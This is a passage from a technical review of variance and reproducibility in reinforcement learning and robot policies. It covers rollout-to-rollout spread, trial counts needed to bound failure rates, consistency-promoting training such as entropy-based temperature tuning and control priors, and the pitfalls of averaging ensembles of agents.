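This does not explain why some SAC agents became less consistent. Tanaka and Mahmood kept settings chosen for networks without normalization, and different learning rates might have worked better, as they did for the cheetah and quadruped. The two algorithms also used different networks. PPO's hidden layers used tanh, which can saturate just as the output can, while SAC's used ReLU, which doesn't flatten out for large positive inputs. Normalization may have helped PPO by keeping its hidden layers out of saturation, but they did not measure this.

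### How much of the spread is unavoidable

Bjorck and colleagues conclude that high variance is not necessarily inherent in reinforcement learning. Their results on the walking task strongly support this. Changing a few lines of code removed nearly all the spread in the agent's scores, even though it still learned by trial and error from its own data, on the same task and for the same reward. The failures on that task therefore came from the design of the networks. Agents with nearly equal scores can still move in different ways, however. The retest does not contradict the conclusion about variance, but it shows that a remedy for one algorithm's failures may do nothing for another's.

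It is harder to tell how much of the remaining spread could be removed. On the reaching task, the combined agents' scores had a standard deviation of 120. For the original agent, testing on ten episodes would produce a standard deviation of about 133 even if all the agents were equally good. The combined agent succeeds more often, so its scores probably vary less between episodes, but some of the spread must still come from testing rather than training.

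Chance also affects when an agent first finds a rare reward. Better networks can preserve an agent's ability to learn from a late discovery, but the timing will still vary between runs unless the agent also explores more effectively or receives more informative rewards.

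## One trained policy run many times

A trained policy's score can vary widely from one rollout to the next, even when its weights are fixed. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, measured this variation on five Atari games. They trained ten agents per game with each of three algorithms, including PPO, and had every agent play its game 100 times with fixed weights. They left out the random action repeats that researchers often add to these games, so the policies themselves probably caused much of the variation, because they draw each move at random from learned probabilities.

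On Breakout, PPO averaged 209.3 points with a standard error of 3.2. If that error was calculated over all 1,000 games, the standard deviation of single-game scores was 3.2 × √1,000, or about 101 points. Individual scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the game's first level.

The score distributions also had different shapes for different reasons. On Q\*bert, the scores of individual agents trained with the A2C algorithm had two separate peaks, and few games ended near the average of 2,425. On Space Invaders, two peaks appeared only when Clary and colleagues pooled the agents' scores. In another case, all ten agents had much the same wide distribution, so if each had played only one game, the variation between games would have looked like variation between training runs.

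Wide distributions make it risky to choose a policy from a few rollouts. Suppose five of ten candidates are steady, with an average return of 500 and a standard deviation of 20, and the other five are variable, with an average of 450 and a standard deviation of 200. If we run each candidate five times and choose the one with the highest single score, we will almost always pick a variable one. If we choose by the mean of the five rollouts, we will still pick a variable one about three times in four. With 100 rollouts each, choosing by the mean picks a variable one only about 2 percent of the time. Clary and colleagues recommend playing many games, showing the full distribution and correcting for the selection, for example by testing the winner again on new games.

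### Trading average return against spread

Flageat and colleagues call the consistency of a single policy its reproducibility, and define it as the dispersion of the policy's returns over many rollouts. They recommend measuring it with the median absolute deviation, or MAD:

MAD = median(|Rᵢ − median(R)|)

For returns of 700, 790, 800, 805 and 830, the median is 800. The distances from it are 100, 10, 0, 5 and 30, and their median, the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 10. If the first return were 0 instead of 700, the MAD would still be 10.

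Flageat and colleagues chose the MAD because it resists outliers, but in a reliability test the outliers may be the failures. Their hypothetical breakfast robot burns the eggs 15 percent of the time. If all its other breakfasts were equally good, the MAD and their alternative, the interquartile range, would both be zero, while the standard deviation would be above zero.

To compare policies, they combine average and spread in a lower confidence bound:

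LCB = P − ασ

P is the average return, σ is the chosen measure of spread, and α is a weight that the user sets. When α = 0, the bound equals P. The name comes from Bayesian optimization. The bound is not a confidence interval for the average. More rollouts make the estimate of the bound more precise but do not bring the bound closer to P.

Flageat and colleagues tested four methods on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, adding random errors to its actions during both training and testing. The methods were SAC, TD3, evolution strategies (ES) and a version of ES called R-ES. ES makes random changes to a policy's weights and moves toward the changes that raise the return of a whole episode. R-ES also rewards a low standard deviation over 32 repeated rollouts. They trained ten agents with each method and ran each agent 256 times. The figures below are interquartile means over the ten agents,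 and σ is the standard deviation. The last column is calculated from the other two, so it is approximate.

| Method | Average return (α = 0) | Lower confidence bound (α = 2) | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 6,752 | 3,523 | 1,614 |
| TD3 | 5,003 | 3,520 | 741 |
| ES | 4,349 | 3,987 | 181 |
| R-ES | 4,790 | 4,674 | 58 |

SAC has by far the highest average, but at α = 2 it falls to third place and R-ES comes first. SAC and R-ES are level when

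6,752 − 1,614α = 4,790 − 58α

which gives α = 1.26. A user who can simply repeat a bad attempt would choose a smaller α and prefer SAC. Someone whose robot breaks when it falls would choose a larger one.

The trade-off does not arise everywhere. On Half-Cheetah with noisy actions, SAC still leads at α = 2, with 2,662 against 2,054 for R-ES.

The meaning of a given α also depends on the measure of spread. When only the Ant's starting state and the simulator's ordinary randomness varied, SAC averaged 7,269 and R-ES 5,156. With the standard deviation as σ, R-ES overtakes SAC at an α of about 2.8. With the MAD, it does so at about 1,270, because SAC's MAD was only 1.7 while its standard deviation was about 770. This suggests that most rollouts were almost identical and a few went badly wrong. For example, a policy that normally earns 7,437 but loses about 3,700 points in 4.5 percent of rollouts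 would have the same mean, median and standard deviation as those reported for SAC. A user who looked only at the MAD would think this policy almost perfectly consistent despite those failures.

Policies with steady returns can still move differently each time. Flageat and colleagues also measured the robot's gait by recording how long each foot touched the ground. R-ES was consistent on this measure too. ES had steady returns on Ant, but its gait on Half-Cheetah was much less consistent. This matters if people work near a robot and need to predict its movements.

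### A robot arm tested on the same ten placements

Researchers rarely run a policy 256 times on a physical robot. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, ran 1,340 rollouts in total on an arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars, and repeated some tests with the same saved policy. The arm had 30 seconds to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket, ignoring two red balls. In each block of tests, one policy tried each of ten fixed ball arrangements once. An operator put the balls back by hand after every attempt.

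These policies learned from demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. The operator recorded the task by steering the arm remotely, and training adjusted each policy to reproduce the recorded movements, with no reward or exploration. The spread between training runs therefore can't be carried over to reinforcement learning, where each agent generates its own data. Both kinds of policy share the same testing problem, though, since they act in a feedback loop once trained and a few attempts give an equally rough estimate of their success rates.

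Cowling compared four policies. ACT and Diffusion Policy started without any robot experience. ACT predicts a sequence of 100 actions at a time, and Diffusion Policy produces its sequences by gradually removing noise from random values. SmolVLA and π0.5 are larger models that had already trained on data from other robots and also receive a written instruction. Cowling trained each on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations, usually with several seeds. The table gives successes out of attempts:

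| Policy | 12 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1/40 | 11/40 | 18/40 | 37/40 | 35/40 |
| π0.5 | 16/40 | 28/40 | 27/40 | 30/40 | 29/40 |
| SmolVLA | 2/40 | 4/40 | 21/40 | 14/40 | 15/40 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0/20 | 6/20 | 25/50 | 6/30 | 12/30 |

The results for Diffusion Policy come from a second training attempt. After the first, the arm never started moving in 106 of 110 episodes. In the demonstrations, the operator typically paused for 2.8 seconds before moving, and the policy had apparently learned to stay still. After Cowling cut the pause from the training data, the arm failed to start in only 15 of 150 episodes. The results in the π0.5 row also come from the better of two training methods. The policy trained with the other method, which adjusted only 0.07 percent of the model's weights, succeeded in 4 of 110 episodes.

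Repeating a test often changed the result. In 12 comparisons between two blocks of ten attempts with the same saved policy, the number of successes differed by 2.0 on average. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the average difference would be about 1.8. The outcome changed on 40 of 120 placements, close to the 44 expected if every attempt succeeded independently at that policy's average rate. One success on a placement was therefore weak evidence that the policy would reliably succeed there. Cowling calculates that two blocks of ten must differ by about six successes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

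Cowling tested whether training runs differed by more than this noise by dividing the variation between blocks by the variation that independent attempts would produce. A ratio of 1 means that the noise is enough to account for the variation between blocks.

| Policy | Between training runs | Between tests of one saved policy |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1.4 | Not repeated |
| π0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| SmolVLA | 1.6 | Not repeated |
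| Diffusion Policy | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Only the 3.0 for Diffusion Policy is significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.02). With 100 demonstrations, the policy trained from one of its two seeds succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The policy from the other seed succeeded in 0 of 10, and in 0 of 10 again when Cowling repeated the test. The arm moved in all these episodes. Both policies usually missed the ball with their first grasp, so success depended mostly on recovering from the miss. The first policy recovered and reached the ball in 7 of 10 episodes, and the second did so in 2 of 20.

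The evidence that a single Diffusion Policy fails to repeat its own score is weaker (p = 0.07). The largest change was in a saved policy trained on 200 demonstrations, which scored 7 of 10 and then 2 of 10 six days later. If its true success rate had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would occur at most about 4 percent of the time in a single comparison. But this was the largest gap in 12 comparisons, and the chance of at least one such gap among 12 can be as high as 40 percent. The light in the room also varied between blocks and may have contributed to the change, since brighter light had helped the first version of Diffusion Policy start moving. The ranking of Diffusion Policy as the least repeatable is also provisional, because there were only two seeds for each number of demonstrations.

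SmolVLA's training runs also seemed to differ in how often the arm started moving. With 200 demonstrations, its four seeds failed to start in 8, 7, 4 and 0 out of 10 episodes each. Once the arm was moving, their success rates were similar. SmolVLA had trained on demonstrations that still contained the initial pause, and Cowling suggests that the seeds learned the pause to different degrees.

Larger simulated tests are much more repeatable. *PINT* (2026) tested one saved manipulation policy three times on 50 tasks, with 5,000 rollouts each time, and measured success rates of 68.3, 68.7 and 68.9 percent. Reusing the same random seeds does not guarantee the same score. *WorldToken* (2026) tested each of 50 policies three times on the same 1,150 episodes with the same seeds. The gap between a policy's highest and lowest success rates was typically 1.4 percentage points and reached 4.1.

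For agents trained by reinforcement learning, the effect of test noise depends on how the experimenter summarizes the results. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained 60 agents to find a ball in a small grid world and retested each three times. About ten pairs of agents were enough to detect a 10-point difference in final success rate between two network designs. Many researchers instead report whether each agent "acquired" the task, which here meant passing a threshold on two consecutive tests. Test noise accounted for 76 percent of the variation in that pass/fail measure, and detecting the same difference would have taken about a hundred pairs.

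### How many trials a failure rate needs

With 100 demonstrations, three of the four ACT policies succeeded in all ten attempts. The failure rate that such a result can rule out follows from a short calculation. If a policy fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

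(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give bounds of 13.9 percent after 20 clean trials and 5.8 percent after 50. For the ten clean trials of an ACT policy, the bound is 26 percent. A claim that a policy fails in less than 1 percent of trials needs about 300 without a failure, and more if any occur:

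| Failure rate to rule out | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 trials | 46 trials | 61 trials |
| 1% or more | 299 trials | 473 trials | 628 trials |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 trials | about 4,740 trials | about 6,290 trials |

(The experimenter has to fix the number of trials in advance. Adding trials after each failure until the bound looks good enough makes the stated confidence too high.)

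A policy also needs to be considerably better than claimed to have a good chance of passing. With a 0.5 percent failure rate, it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. With a 0.1 percent failure rate, the chance is 74 percent.

On Cowling's arm, a successful ACT episode took about 17 seconds and resetting the balls took 20, so 300 trials without a failure would take about three hours. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1 percent would take about 30 hours. The scoring would also have to be more accurate. When Cowling checked the operator's notes against the recordings, 16 of the 473 successes in the notes were actually failures. At that error rate, a policy could fail several times in 300 trials without any of the failures being recorded.

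Comparing two policies can take just as many trials. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeds in 13 of 20 trials and another in 14 of 20, a difference too small to show that either is better. Gao and colleagues calculate that having an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60 and 70 percent takes about 356 trials per policy.

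The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and run under the same conditions. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) lists two common ways to break this assumption: continuing to test until enough attempts have succeeded, and testing while the light changes, for example at sunset. Splitting one long rollout into pieces does not create more independent trials, and Gao and colleagues point out that an episode of 1,000 control steps counts as one. The bound applies only to episodes of the tested length, because the chance of failure accumulates with time.

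Even with 300 independent trials, a bound on the success rate holds only for the conditions the experimenter sampled. Vincent and colleagues tested a robot that pours ice from a red cup. With unfamiliar objects on the table, none of them red, the robot succeeded in 38 of 50 attempts, which gives a 95 percent lower bound of 64 percent on its success rate. When they put another red object on the table, it succeeded in 4 of 50, and the bound fell to 3.5 percent.

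A narrow set of starting states causes the same problem. One of the ACT policies with a perfect score also attempted ten other placements, once each, and succeeded on only six. The lower score could be due to chance, but repeating the original ten placements would not show whether it was. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) shows that when a test uses K randomly chosen configurations, the variance of the measured average can't fall below σ²/K, however often the robot repeats each one. Here σ² is the variance of the true success rates across configurations.

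Cowling's results for π0.5 show how large this limit can be. With all its models combined, successes ranged from 6 of 20 on the hardest placement to 17 of 20 on the easiest. After subtracting the variation expected by chance, the standard deviation between placements is about 15 percentage points. With ten placements, the smallest possible standard error is 15/√10, or about 5 points. Even unlimited repetition of those ten placements would leave a margin of about 10 points either way for the average over all possible placements. A better use of 300 trials is to draw a new starting state for each one from the range in which the policy will operate.

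Choosing the best of several policies can also undermine the result. Suppose ten policies each fail in exactly 1 percent of trials. Each has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, so there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will. Anyone who keeps that policy and reports only those 300 trials will claim a failure rate below 1 percent with more confidence than the evidence allows. Running another 300 trials after choosing the policy avoids this problem. Retraining with a new seed produces a different policy, so the earlier trials no longer count.

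## Making training runs agree and combining their agents

Engineers can deal with variation between training runs by changing the training so that runs produce similar policies, or by training several agents and combining their outputs into one controller.

### What counts as agreement

Two agents can do equally well in different ways. In a gridworld experiment in *Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2023), one run of an algorithm produced a policy more likely to reach the left goal, and another run produced one more likely to reach the right goal. To prevent this, the paper requires that two runs output exactly the same policy with high probability. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) extended such guarantees from small tables of states to linear models, but there is still no comparable guarantee for neural networks.

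Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set a looser goal that suits neural networks. They define the behavioral consistency of an algorithm as

V = average of D(π₁(·|s), π₂(·|s)) over pairs of runs and over states s

Here π₁(·|s) is the set of probabilities that the first run's policy gives to the possible actions in state s, and D measures how far two such sets differ. A lower V means more consistent runs. For D they use a form of the KL divergence:

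KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a))

The KL divergence is zero when p and q are identical, and large when p often picks actions that q almost never picks.

The states come from rollouts of the algorithm's own policies, so V excludes differences between policies in states that none of them visits, and two algorithms are usually compared on different states. A policy that always took the same action would give a perfect V of zero, so V is only useful alongside the return.

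### Why randomness brings policies together

A training run usually can't imitate policies from other runs because it has no access to them, but it can stay close to a reference policy that all runs share. Hussing and colleagues use the policy that picks every action with equal probability. The entropy term in SAC already pulls agents toward this policy, and a weight called the temperature, α, sets how strongly. When there is a fixed list of actions, the best policy under an objective with this term gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where the Q-value, Q(s, a), is the critic's estimate of the return from taking action a in state s.

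Suppose there are two actions. The critic in run 1 gives them Q-values of 1 and 0, and the critic in run 2 gives them 0 and 1. The runs disagree completely about which action is better, but the difference between their policies depends on the temperature:

| Temperature | Run 1 picks the first action | Run 2 picks the first action | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 10.0 |
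| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 62% | 38% | 0.12 |

Hussing and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let Δ be the largest difference between the two runs' Q-values for any action in a state. If both policies use the same temperature of at least Δ/κ, the KL divergence between them is at most 2κ.

The proof starts from the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of an action, which has two parts:

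log(π₁(a)/π₂(a)) = (Q₁(a) − Q₂(a))/α + log(Z₂/Z₁)

Z₁ and Z₂ are the sums that make each policy's probabilities add up to 1. The first part of the log ratio is at most Δ/α. Every term in Z₂ is at most exp(Δ/α) times the matching term in Z₁, so the second part is also at most Δ/α. The KL divergence is an average of these log ratios, so it can't exceed 2Δ/α, which is at most 2κ.

In the example Δ is 1, so a temperature of 2 gives κ = 0.5 and guarantees a divergence of at most 1. The actual divergence is only 0.12, partly because Z₁ and Z₂ happen to be equal.

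This agreement lowers the expected value. At a temperature of 2, run 1 takes the action it considers better only 62 percent of the time, so by its own estimates the average value falls from almost 1 to 0.62. A second theorem shows that most of this loss can be temporary. If both runs update their Q-values exactly and use the same temperature, their disagreement shrinks by at least the factor γ at every iteration. The temperature can then fall with the disagreement to a chosen minimum. With two actions, γ = 0.99 and a minimum of 0.01, the lasting error in the Q-values is at most about 0.7, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step gives a value of 100.

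*Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) gave earlier evidence that an entropy term can keep runs from splitting into good and bad groups. For a simulated swimmer, 80 percent of DDPG policies learned to move forward, and the other 20 percent settled on a worse backward motion. On a task with a choice of passages, only 60 percent of DDPG policies chose the lower one, while every policy trained with the entropy term succeeded. The entropy term kept both options open until the agent had learned which was better.

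### Estimating disagreement within one run

The theorem needs the Q-values of both runs, but a single run has only its own. Hussing and colleagues therefore use the two critics that TD3 and most versions of SAC already train. The critics start with different random weights, so the difference between them gives some indication of how much two separate runs would differ. The resulting algorithm, Q-value Expectile Disagreement (QED), sets the temperature separately for each state:

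1. Draw eight actions from the current policy.
2. For each action, calculate the absolute difference between the two critics' estimates.
3. Summarize the eight differences by their 0.9 expectile, a kind of average that gives values above it nine times the weight of values below it.
4. Divide the result by kd, where d is the number of action dimensions and k is a setting chosen by the user. A smaller k means a higher temperature and more agreement.
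5. Keep the temperature between a floor and a cap of 0.2.

Suppose the critics differ by 0.1 on seven of the actions and by 0.5 on the eighth. The mean difference is 0.15, the largest is 0.5, and the expectile is 0.325. For a robot with six motors and k = 0.4, the temperature is then 0.325/2.4, or about 0.14. With k = 0.2 it would be 0.27, so the cap would reduce it to 0.2.

The theorem uses the largest difference over all actions, but a search for it would tend to find actions that the agent has never tried, where both critics' estimates are unreliable. The expectile covers only actions that the policy might take. The floor is SAC's ordinary temperature, which the agent adjusts during training. Without this floor, two critics that both output zero before the first reward would seem to agree perfectly, and the agent would stop exploring.

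To test whether two critics can stand in for two runs, Hussing and colleagues compared the disagreement between critics early in training with the disagreement between seeds on each of 18 tasks. Critic disagreement explained 77 percent of the variation in seed disagreement, which is good evidence that critics disagree more on tasks where runs disagree more. QED also needs this relationship to hold from state to state within a task, which the comparison doesn't test. The two critics also learn from the same data, so they may agree on a mistake that a run with different data would not make. Hussing and colleagues argue that the runs' data will stay similar if their policies stay close from the start.

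### How a high temperature can ruin the critic

Even if randomness makes runs agree, keeping the temperature high throughout training can cause problems. Hussing and colleagues show this in a toy task with a single state. The action is a number between −5 and 5, and the reward has two equal peaks, at −2 and 2. They gave a SAC agent only recorded actions between −3 and 0, and did not let it collect more.

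At a temperature of 0.1, the policy settled on the peak at −2. The critic overestimated actions outside the recorded range, but the policy was too narrow to sample them, so the errors did no harm. At 0.15, the policy spread over the whole range early in training. The critic then had to evaluate actions it had no data on, and its estimates began to grow without limit. The policy moved toward the overestimated actions and missed both real peaks.

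An agent that can collect new data would eventually discover such errors, so the toy task exaggerates the danger. But the same problem appeared in the full experiments. At the strongest level of agreement, agents with a fixed high temperature scored about 7 percent lower on average than QED agents because more individual runs failed.

Hussing and colleagues therefore added QED to two algorithms with some protection against such errors. SAC-LN is SAC with layer normalization, which stops the critic's estimates from growing without limit. MAD-SAC also trains its critics on data from a learned model of the task, to cover actions the agent has not tried.

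### Results on 18 tasks

They trained ten agents with each version on each of 18 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, for two million steps per run, then tested every final policy in 20 rollouts. QED cut the KL divergence between runs by about two orders of magnitude for both algorithms. A well-chosen k did not reduce the return, but the strongest settings reduced it by about 5 percent for MAD-SAC and more than 10 percent for SAC-LN. Learning was also slower, because an agent has to keep exploring until its critics agree.

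A hundredfold reduction in KL divergence does not by itself mean that the agents act more alike. These policies draw each action from a Gaussian distribution before limiting it to the allowed range. For two Gaussians with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same standard deviation σ, the divergence is

KL = (μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2σ²)

If σ grows tenfold, the divergence falls a hundredfold even if the means stay equally far apart. To check for this, Hussing and colleagues ran the MAD-SAC policies for 100 steps and measured the distance between their actions. QED also reduced this distance considerably, so it had brought the policies closer together, not just made them more random. In the cheetah running task, one ordinary agent began with a small hop, another by walking and a third with a medium hop followed by a larger jump. All three QED agents they compared began with a wide jump.

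QED's effect on returns was less uniform. It narrowed the 95 percent confidence interval for the interquartile mean by up to half with MAD-SAC, but not with SAC-LN, because some SAC-LN runs became unstable and failed. Agents can therefore have similar action probabilities on average and still have widely spread returns.

Every version had ten runs per task, so a narrower confidence interval indicates that the results varied less, although the interval doesn't measure spread directly. If its width fell by half, the standard deviation of the results probably fell by about half too. Matching that precision with ordinary runs would have taken around 40 per task.

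The interval doesn't measure how bad the next agent might be. With all tasks pooled, the interquartile mean leaves out the lowest 45 of 180 runs, so a few complete failures could have little effect on the interval. The individual scores of the ten agents on each task would be more useful to someone who has to deploy one.

More direct evidence comes from making a one-legged robot hop, a task on which results usually vary a great deal between runs. With k = 0.2, all the MAD-SAC runs converged to the same performance. On tasks with more action dimensions, making runs agree reduced performance more, and the divergence often stayed above 1, which Hussing and colleagues consider too high for policies to remain similar over many steps.

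### Pulling every run toward a known controller

Choosing actions at random is a poor way to control most machines. If an engineer already has a rough controller, it can serve as a more useful common reference. Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, combine the learned command with the command from such a controller, which they call the control prior:

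u = u_learned/(1 + λ) + λu_prior/(1 + λ)

With λ = 4, the learned policy contributes a fifth of the command and the prior four fifths. The prior is the same in every run, so only the learned part varies with the seed. Multiplying that part by 1/5 divides its variance by 25. In general, the policy variance caused by noisy training updates falls by a factor of (1 + λ)².

The drawback is bias toward the prior. If commands range from −1 to 1 and λ = 4, the learned part can move the combined command by at most 0.2 in either direction. When the prior pushes right at full force and the learned part correctly pushes left at full force, the combined controller still pushes right at 60 percent of full force.

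Cheng and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, with five or six seeds for each setting. For a cart-pole, they designed the prior from a model whose masses and lengths were wrong by about 60 percent. DDPG combined with this prior learned faster, scored higher and varied less than DDPG alone. The best λ was about 4. With more weight on the prior, variance kept falling but performance fell too. They found a similar pattern in a racing simulator and when controlling the fourth car in a line of five using recorded traffic data.

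They calculated the variance in their plots over all episodes in all runs, so it combines variation between runs with variation between episodes. Another of their tests shows more clearly that the prior has to remain in use, because the results still varied widely when they used it only to pretrain the policy.

A robust prior can also guarantee stability, which entropy can't. If the prior stabilizes the system within some region, and the model's errors and the learned policy's deviations from the prior are bounded, then the state will move into a smaller region around the target and stay there, even during training. The size of this smaller region is at most the sum of a term from the learned policy, which shrinks in proportion to 1/(1 + λ), and a term from the model's errors, which doesn't depend on λ. Cheng and colleagues say they don't know how bad a prior can be before it stops helping.

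### Averaging independent errors

The other response accepts that agents differ and tries to make their errors cancel. Lindenberg, Nordqvist and Lindahl (2020), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Ensembles*, give the basic formula for k predictors whose errors average zero:

mean squared error of the average = (1 + ρ(k − 1))σ²/k

Here σ² is the mean squared error of each predictor and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two. If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and averaging divides the variance by k, so four agents would have a quarter of the variance of one and half the standard deviation. Averaging does not reduce the variance if the errors are perfectly correlated. If ρ is 0.5, four agents still have 62.5 percent of the original variance, and no number of agents can bring it below 50 percent.

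Lindenberg and colleagues trained five agents separately on each of five Atari games. To combine them, they averaged the agents' Q-values for every action and took the action with the highest average. The table shows the best scores during training:

| Game | Single agents, average | Five agents combined |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 12,998 | 39,413 |
| Berzerk | 795 | 890 |
| Breakout | 444 | 515 |
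| Kung-Fu Master | 27,984 | 25,826 |
| Space Invaders | 1,429 | 1,850 |

The combined controller tripled the score on Asterix but did slightly worse than the average single agent on Kung-Fu Master. Each combined score comes from only one set of five agents, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Averaging Q-values makes sense only if the agents estimate them on comparable scales. *SEERL* (2020) argues that independently trained agents don't, and recommends letting them vote on the action instead. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024), majority voting significantly improved scores on almost all the Atari games tested, although those agents learned from shared data.

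### When the average action is the wrong one

With continuous actions, such as steering angles, the simplest method is to average them. The formula for independent errors applies only when all the agents are aiming at the same correct action, but there can be two. For example, when a car approaches an obstacle, one agent may steer left and another right. Either action would avoid the obstacle, but their average would steer the car straight into it.

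The same thing would happen in the toy task with reward peaks at −2 and 2. Two agents that chose different peaks would each earn almost the maximum reward, but their average action, 0, would earn less than 4 percent of the maximum. Averaging is safe when the value of an action, plotted against the action, is a single hump that curves downward everywhere. The value of the average action is then at least as high as the average value of the agents' own actions.

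Imitation learning has a closely related problem: a policy trained on conflicting demonstrations may learn their average. In *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), a robot learned to push a block past an obstacle from 100 demonstrations, half going left and half going right. Ordinary imitation learning produced a policy that pushed the block straight ahead. Such failures are not always frequent. On an obstacle-avoidance task in *Energy-Score Stabilized Attentive Mixture-Density Policy* (2026), averaging made a deterministic policy fail in 7.0 percent of trials. The rate was 2.5 percent or lower for the paper's proposed policies, which can represent several options. *ODE Policy* (2026) notes that only a small part of robot tasks involve such clearly distinct choices.

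In *Swarm Behavior Cloning*, Nüßlein, Zorn and colleagues (2024) separately trained six policies to imitate one demonstration of a simulated moon landing. At one point in the episode, the demonstrating expert's critic rated the average of the six actions below every one of them. This happened more often in states where the policies disagreed strongly, which were typically rare in the training data.

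To fix this, they train the policies to agree before averaging them. They add a penalty during training for differences between the policies' hidden layers, which makes the outputs more similar too. On Half-Cheetah, with eight demonstrations and five seeds, the mean score rose from 0.17 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert.

Too much agreement would remove the benefit of averaging, because errors that all the agents share don't cancel. Averaging works best when, for example, the agents all choose to go left but make independent errors in how sharply they turn.

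Replacing the average with a rule that picks one group of actions also avoids the problem. Duell and Udluft (2013) tested several such rules in *Ensembles for Continuous Actions in Reinforcement Learning*. One takes the action with the most other actions close to it. Another repeatedly discards the action farthest from the mean until two remain. Suppose five agents propose steering commands of −0.8, −0.75, −0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. The mean is −0.15, which is almost straight ahead. The first rule gives −0.75. The second discards 0.8, then 0.7, then either −0.8 or −0.7, and the remaining two average −0.725 or −0.775.

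Duell and Udluft combined 25 policies at a time on a pole swing-up task and a simulated gas turbine. All the rules for combining them, including the plain mean, gave comparable results, so these tasks probably had few conflicts like one policy choosing left while another chooses right. Every combined controller swung the pole up, although some did so late or couldn't hold it steady. Many of the single policies performed poorly, even with longer training.

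### Four agents controlling electricity

*Distributed Ensembles of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Electricity Control* (Pochelu, Petiton and Conche, 2022), an early large comparison of combined controllers, reported that four agents together earned 46 percent more reward than a single agent and gave 3.6 times more reproducible results. The researchers tested two algorithms, DQN and DDPG, on both a simulated electric motor and a simulated small power grid. They built 100 groups of four agents that differed only in their seeds, and averaged the agents' outputs. For comparison, they trained 400 agents with varied settings and selected the best single agents.

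To measure reproducibility, they took the three best configurations of each kind and retrained them with four seeds. They then divided the standard deviation of the returns by the mean. The two headline figures are medians over the four combinations of simulator and algorithm:

| Case | Reward, relative to best single agent | Improvement in reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 5.08 |
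| 3 | 1.38 | 2.95 |
| 4 | 19.1 | 0.83 |

The combined controller earned slightly less in the first case and was less reproducible in the fourth. No single case showed both headline figures. The standard deviations come from only four seeds, so the improvement factors are rough. Still, reproducibility improved about threefold or more in three of the four cases. Averaging four independent errors would only halve the standard deviation. The larger improvement may come from avoiding occasional bad decisions that would have spoiled the rest of a rollout, and some may be due to the varied settings of the single agents.

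Pochelu and colleagues warn that averaging may work less well when agents have explored too little, because the average of several specialized policies could lead the system into states that none of the agents has explored well. Running eight networks instead of one only doubled the time needed to choose an action.

### HypEMBER under sensor noise and wrong parameters

More recent methods train the members of a combined controller together. *SUNRISE* (2020) trains several SAC actors and critics on shared experience. During training, it favors actions on which the critics disagree, because trying them provides new information, and it gives less weight to learning targets on which they disagree. After training, it averages the actors' actions.

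HypEMBER (Botteghi et al., 2026) combines this approach with hypernetworks, networks that generate the weights of other networks. At every step, the hypernetworks generate new weights for five actors and five critics, based on the current measurements and a physical parameter of the system. For the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, this parameter is the strength of the fixed cosine force.

HypEMBER also has an alternative to averaging, which chooses the action that maximizes

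mean of the critics' estimates − λ × standard deviation of the estimates

Suppose the critics' estimates for one action have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, and those for another have a mean of 9.5 and a standard deviation of 1. With λ = 0.25, subtracting λ times the standard deviation from the mean gives scores of 9.0 and 9.25, so the agent takes the second action. During training, the agent instead favors actions on which the critics disagree. Choosing an action by its score also avoids the problem of averaging left and right.

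Botteghi and colleagues trained each method with five seeds on the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation and on a task in which a particle has to reach a target in a swirling flow. HypeRL is an earlier method of theirs that uses hypernetworks with TD3 and a single actor. The table gives the mean training reward and its standard deviation:

| Method | Kuramoto-Sivashinsky | Particle in a flow |
|---|---|---|
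| HypEMBER | −82.9 ± 8.4 | −28.6 ± 5.5 |
| SUNRISE | −143.0 ± 77.9 | −49.3 ± 7.4 |
| HypeRL | −70.4 ± 6.2 | −34.2 ± 1.3 |
| TD3 | −207.9 ± 48.5 | −76.5 ± 5.5 |

On the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, HypEMBER's rewards varied much less than SUNRISE's. HypeRL has only one actor, and its rewards varied even less on both tasks. The improvement in consistency over SUNRISE therefore seems to come mainly from the hypernetworks rather than from combining agents.

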